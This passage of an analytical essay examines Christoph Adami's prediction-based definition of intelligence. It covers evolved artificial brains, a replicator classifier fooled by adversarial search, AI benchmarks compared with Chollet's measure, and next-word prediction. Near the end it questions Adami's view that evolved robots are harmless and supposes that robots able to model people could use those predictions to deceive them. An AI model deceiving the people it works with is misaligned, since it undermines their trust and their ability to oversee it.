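The maze shows one such limit, because a purely reactive animat can't use a signal that has disappeared. But Brooks was attacking the objective, central model that keeps track of every object and stores knowledge independently of how the robot acquired it, not defending pure reaction. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his complaint that critics took him to reject representation altogether. The evolved brains contain no such central model. The best maze animat even used one of its motor nodes as part of its memory, which is much closer to Brooks's own robots than to the model he attacked. So the experiments show that some tasks require some internal state, which he could accept.

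The experimenters made memory necessary by erasing the beacon's signal and making the blocks ambiguous, so any brain that did well had to store something. The experiments show that selection on performance alone can find what to store and how to store it. Small worlds are good for showing this because researchers can record every node and disable any of them.

These experiments are poor evidence about planning or long horizons. Marstaller and colleagues explicitly exclude information about imagined worlds from R, but trying out an action mentally requires imagining a world in which one has taken it. Some of the methods also don't scale to large networks. An exact calculation of integrated information has to compare every way of dividing a network into parts. There are about 10 billion ways to divide 16 nodes, and the number of ways to divide the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* has 458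 digits.

### Evolve or design?

Adami wants to evolve artificial brains instead of designing them. In *Evolving robot brains* (2015), a news release from the American Physical Society, he said that attempts to design human-like intelligence had failed because we don't understand our own brains, but that "we know how evolution works" and can speed it up in a computer. According to the release, his group also put evolved brains into physical robots. In one task, several robots had to leave a room and come back in the same or the reverse order, and they seemed to solve it by signaling their roles to each other with certain movements.

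His Nature commentary made the same case while discussing robots that Antoine Cully and colleagues had built to recover from injury. Before any damage, each robot built a map of promising behaviors by performing many thousands of motions in simulation and recording how well each one worked, for example how far it carried the robot. After the researchers damaged a robot, it tried behaviors from the map, and a learning algorithm used each result to choose the next attempt, assuming that similar behaviors would do about equally well.

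The six-legged robot has 36 control parameters, so a blind search would have been hopeless. But most combinations make no sense for a robot with that body, so the map covers far fewer possibilities. Adami compares this to searching along a line, with only two directions to try, instead of in a sphere, with six.

Adami doubted that this method could extend to planning in uncertain environments, because people had designed the algorithm by hand. Since nobody had designed a robot as quick and adaptable as even the smallest rodents, he thought it might be time to give up on designing brains. He also pointed out that the procedure for making the map is evolutionary, because it varies good behaviors and keeps the best. That is true, but the robots recovered by combining an evolved map with a learning algorithm that people designed. Their recovery supports mixing the two methods at least as much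 as it supports giving up on design.

The larger gap in the argument is that evolution isn't the only alternative to designing a brain by hand. Engineers train neural networks, including those behind today's most capable AI systems, by gradient descent. They calculate how a slight change to each weight would affect the network's errors, adjust all the weights to reduce those errors, and repeat this many times. Nobody has to understand how the finished network works, so Adami's premise that we don't understand brains supports gradient descent as much as evolution. Agents trained this way on timing tasks also develop internal clocks, so world knowledge doesn't have to evolve either.

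Marstaller and colleagues didn't test this alternative, because they evolved their neural networks too. Their results do show how much computation evolution can take. One run took 100 brains through 10,000 generations with 80 blocks each, or 80 million blocks, and 182 of the 200 Markov runs still fell short of a perfect score. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) similarly reports that about 10 percent of populations reach an optimal solution to this task. In the maze, a controller that Edlund and colleagues wrote by hand scored 93 percent, better than anything that evolved. Adami could fairly answer that he recommends evolution for problems that, unlike a small maze, are too hard to solve by hand.

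Evolution has advantages over gradient descent. It can rewire a network, and it works with on-off logic gates, which have no gradient to follow. But someone still has to design the world and the scoring rule. Edlund and colleagues, for example, got memory to evolve by placing a beacon in each doorway and erasing its signal at the right moment.

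## What the definition says about AI systems and their test scores

In his 2015 Nature commentary, Adami acknowledged the success of chess programs, self-driving algorithms and IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but wrote that "true robot intelligence still eludes us". *The Evolutionary Path Towards Sentient Robots*, a talk abstract of his from the same year, gave chess as an example of the specialized arenas in which engineers had had limited success.

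Remarks like these invite the complaint that people redefine intelligence whenever a machine catches up. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that chess had been a proxy for thinking, but suddenly mattered less once IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The complaint doesn't quite fit Adami, because his standard was the quick, sensible behavior of even the smallest rodents, which he thought no robot had matched. But his verdict doesn't follow from the prediction horizon. A strong chess program looks further ahead than its human opponents, so it has the longer horizon within chess. To deny that it is intelligent, one must also require it to be able to predict many kinds of things, and the "temporal radius" doesn't include that requirement.

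In October 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT, Adami wrote in *What gets your attention?* that nobody had yet succeeded in making artificial intelligence. He was discussing whether one can build a model brain that behaves just like a human one, which is a much higher bar than most people set for the term. The post doesn't mention language models.

Adami has since co-written two papers on how classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, go wrong. These papers are the closest he has come to discussing test scores. He doesn't seem to have published anything that applies the horizon to chatbots or their benchmarks, so any judgment of them by his definition is an inference.

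### A classifier that scored 99.97 percent

Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, asked whether machine learning could recognize life on other planets. They used Avida, where a program is defined as alive if it can copy itself. There are 5.43 trillion possible programs of nine instructions, each chosen from a set of 26. Adami and a colleague had already checked them all and found 36,171 that can copy themselves.

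Gupta and Adami trained a small neural network on 80 percent of the replicators, mixed with an equal number of random programs that don't replicate. They then tested it on 7,236 programs that weren't in its training data, half of them replicators. It misclassified two, both non-replicators.

Gupta and Adami then searched for programs that would fool the network. Starting from a sequence of nine instructions, they changed one at a time and kept the change whenever the network became more confident that the program was a replicator. They ran this search 1,560 times. Within 150 steps, the network's average confidence had reached 100 percent, yet none of the runs had found a real replicator. The final programs typically differed from the nearest real replicator in three or four of the nine positions. They conclude that the network had learned roughly what replicators look like, but not the exact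 rules that make them work.

The test score was misleading even without a deliberate search. The network wrongly flagged 2 of 3,618 non-replicators as replicators, a rate of about 1 in 1,800. At that rate, it would raise some 3 billion false alarms across all 5.43 trillion programs, only 36,171 of which are replicators. If it flagged a program picked at random, the chance that the program was a replicator would be roughly 1 in 80,000, though two errors are too few for a precise estimate. The score looked so good because half the programs in the test were replicators.

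Six other kinds of classifier also scored at least 99.9 percent on the test. The search fooled them too, though random forests, which combine many decision trees, resisted somewhat. Gupta and Adami say that all machine learning methods share this weakness, but seven classifiers and one set of tiny programs are not enough to establish that. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) had found a similar gap in image recognition, where well-known networks confidently labeled almost blank pictures. The most modern of the three main networks was the easiest to fool.

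In Adami's view, information is always about a particular environment. A test score likewise measures how much a system knows about the population the test items came from, and it can become useless when that population changes, as a virus's information does when the patient takes a drug. Evolved brains can have the same weakness as trained networks. Adami's own Markov brains misjudged tones when he played them off the beat.

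### Three ways to measure progress

AI companies mostly report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known is Humanity's Last Exam, which tests reasoning across many disciplines. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported a best score of 8 percent. Later models have scored far higher.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued on Mindscape in June 2024 that a system can score highly because it has learned a great deal. He defines intelligence as the ability to look at a problem one has never seen and find a solution. The less data a learning system needs to do this, the more intelligent it is by his definition. By this standard, a hand-written chess program has no intelligence, since the programmer did the thinking in advance. This is a clearer reason for discounting chess than the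 prediction horizon provides. Chollet also created ARC, a set of logic puzzles designed so that their answers would not be in the models' training data.

The three yardsticks reward different changes:

| Change in a system | Benchmark score | Chollet's efficiency | Adami's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| It memorizes more facts that the test covers | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the facts help it forecast |
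| It learns a new game from 10 examples instead of 1,000 | Unchanged, unless the test includes new games | Rises | Unchanged |
| It forecasts three days ahead as well as it used to forecast two | Unchanged, unless the test includes forecasts | Unchanged, if the gain came from more data | Rises |

A rise in exam scores is hard to express in Adami's terms, because exam questions have answers that somebody already knows. A model that answers them better than chance has information, but that information need not concern the future. Higher scores could still be indirect evidence that a model can predict further ahead. Adami attributes much of humans' ability to predict far ahead to writing and mathematics, and a model that has mastered both has the same tools.

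A person born before the invention of writing had as good a brain as any astronomer but could not predict nearly as far ahead. Chollet's measure handles this case better than Adami's definition because it compares skill with the experience used to acquire it, so it can rate the two people as equally intelligent.

Task scores also don't always agree with one another, so even the ranking of models depends on the test. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes a new test on which some newer language models seem less smart than older ones.

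Others think that enough task evidence of different kinds can settle the matter. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes an argument by Belkin, Danks and two colleagues, who replace a single test with a series of increasingly demanding levels. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that leading language models already meet the first two. They also warn against confusing what intelligence requires with what humans have only because of how they evolved. Adami would resist that last step, because he thinks intelligence exists to increase fitness.

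### Forecasting hurricanes

The horizon works best as a measure in weather forecasting, where people already compare forecasts made the same number of days ahead. If a new hurricane model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, the horizon at that level of accuracy has grown by half. Adami's definition doesn't set an accuracy threshold, but in this comparison the accuracy of the older forecasts serves as one.

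If the model also predicted the paths of storms better than the best human forecasters, it would have a longer horizon than they have in that field, but hardly anyone would conclude that it was more intelligent than they are. It couldn't forecast an election or work out that an email will annoy a colleague. As with the almanac, a long horizon in one field may show only that the field is predictable, or that somebody built a good tool for it.

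One could repair the definition by requiring a system to predict far ahead in many fields. Somebody would then have to choose the fields, weight them, and set the accuracy required in each. The result would be a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For an animal, Adami could choose the fields by how much they affect fitness, but it is much less clear what could replace fitness for a language model.

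A benchmark made of forecasts would still have an advantage over an exam. Nobody knows the answers when the system makes its predictions, so they can't have leaked into its training data. Chollet designed his puzzles to avoid such leaks. But scoring a forecast means waiting for the outcome. That takes five days for a five-day forecast, and nobody will ever score a forecast for 100 million years from now. Such a benchmark would also have to include questions about what people will do.

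### Does predicting the next word count?

Language models are first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. A film from Antikythera shows why this can require more than counting which words tend to follow others. Completing "in stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is" requires the height of the mountain, the thickness of a penny and some arithmetic, which gives about 3.9 million. Completing "when the cat knocked over my water glass, the keyboard got" requires information about what spilled water does to a keyboard.

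Adami's formula for information applies here directly. Let W be the next word and C the text before it. The context then supplies

I(W:C) = H(W) − H(W|C).

Suppose that 1,024 words are equally likely without any context, which is an uncertainty of 10 bits. If the sentence about the cat leaves only "wet" and "soaked", both equally likely, the uncertainty falls to 1 bit, so the context has provided 9 bits of information.

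This is information about text, though, which is an imperfect guide to the world. If most people who write about a topic repeat the same mistake, the best prediction of the next word is that mistake. A model that learns the mistake gains information about what people write but not about the topic. Text is a better guide when writers are mostly right, as they are about spilled water.

A language model's prediction horizon can be much longer than the single word it is trained to predict. A model that can give the date of an eclipse years away has a horizon of years in that field. Similarly, people can forecast eclipses even though evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving offspring.

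Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose 2025 book ties both life and intelligence to prediction, goes much further. In an interview with the Poggio Lab, he said he finds it "extremely confusing" when people deny that these models have general intelligence. He admits that their abilities are uneven but says they are better than most people at many things. He also said he had not at all expected next-word prediction to achieve this, although there was already a tradition of seeing the brain as calculating the probability of the future given the past. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* argues more generally that the success of language models shows that intelligence fundamentally involves statistical modeling of the future.

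Adami defines intelligence as prediction, but his evidence that AI models are intelligent is that they perform many tasks well. Because the models were trained to predict, this suggests that prediction is one way to become intelligent. It doesn't show that intelligence consists of prediction. A student can become a good doctor by passing exams, but that doesn't mean medicine consists of exams.

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens understand intelligent behavior as adaptive control, so for them accurate prediction isn't enough unless it helps an agent cope with a changing environment. A system that only completed sentences would fall short by that standard, however accurate it was. Adami partly shares this view. In his 2023 column, he requires the bearer of intelligence to use its information to succeed, which a pure text predictor doesn't do. But he takes sensors and muscles for granted and looks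 for intelligence in the brain between them, so lacking a body shouldn't by itself disqualify a system for him.

The objection is also weaker now, because current models do more than complete text. Chollet described how companies employ thousands of people to write and correct answers for the models to learn from, and Nautilus notes that newer models also learn by trial and error. Companies run them as agents that take an action, see the result and decide what to do next. Such an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, as the cat chasing the chipmunk does. Nautilus reports that in 2026 ChatGPT came up with the main logical step in solving Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old mathematics problem, although Chollet had said in 2024 that language models can't invent anything, because they only interpolate between examples.

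### Robots as naive as infants

In 2015 Adami thought there was nothing to fear from the machines he wanted to build, although his definition might suggest that a machine that sees further ahead than people could outmaneuver them. In the abstract of his talk, he argued that evolved robots would be no threat because their brains would develop at the same speed as people's and they would begin life "as naive as an infant". In the news release *Evolving robot brains*, he said that a robot would be born with instincts and a capacity to learn, and would need "a decade or two" of exploration and training to reach human-level intelligence.

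The argument leaves out what happens after the decade or two. Humans also start as infants, and some grow up to be dangerous. Slow development gives people time to notice and correct problems, but it doesn't guarantee a harmless adult. A robot that is naive about the world could still have harmful instincts, because its instincts would come from whatever its ancestors had to do to score well in the simulation.

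Copying is a bigger difficulty. Nobody can copy a 20-year-old's brain into a newborn, but anyone with access to a digital brain can copy everything it has learned, in far less time than the learning took. The first robot might need 20 years of training, but the second could start where the first finished. A thousand robots could also explore different places and pool what they learned.

Even the first robot might not need so long. Adami's plan relied on speeding up evolution inside a computer, and the same could be done with learning. A few months after the talk, his own commentary in Nature described how Cully's robots drew on the experience of "a simulated lifetime" before they had to cope with an injury. The slow pace he predicted depends on the robots learning about the real world only by moving around in it.

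Today's language models learn very differently. Before anyone uses them, they are trained on a large part of what people have ever written, so they are far from naive when first used. Companies run many copies of the same model at once and release more capable models every few months. Each release is a different model rather than a single model maturing, but the pace of releases matters more to people who have to live with the results.

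None of this strictly refutes Adami, who was talking about evolved robots that learn by interacting with the world. But the reassurance depends on owners choosing to train each robot from scratch, even though copying a trained one would be much cheaper.

He also wanted these robots to understand each other. According to the release, he believed the best route to self-aware machines was to evolve them in complicated worlds where they have to interact, because a robot that models another robot's brain is "thinking about thinking". A robot with that skill might learn to model people as well. It could then predict people's actions, the one area that Adami largely excluded from the human record, and use those predictions to cooperate with us or deceive us.
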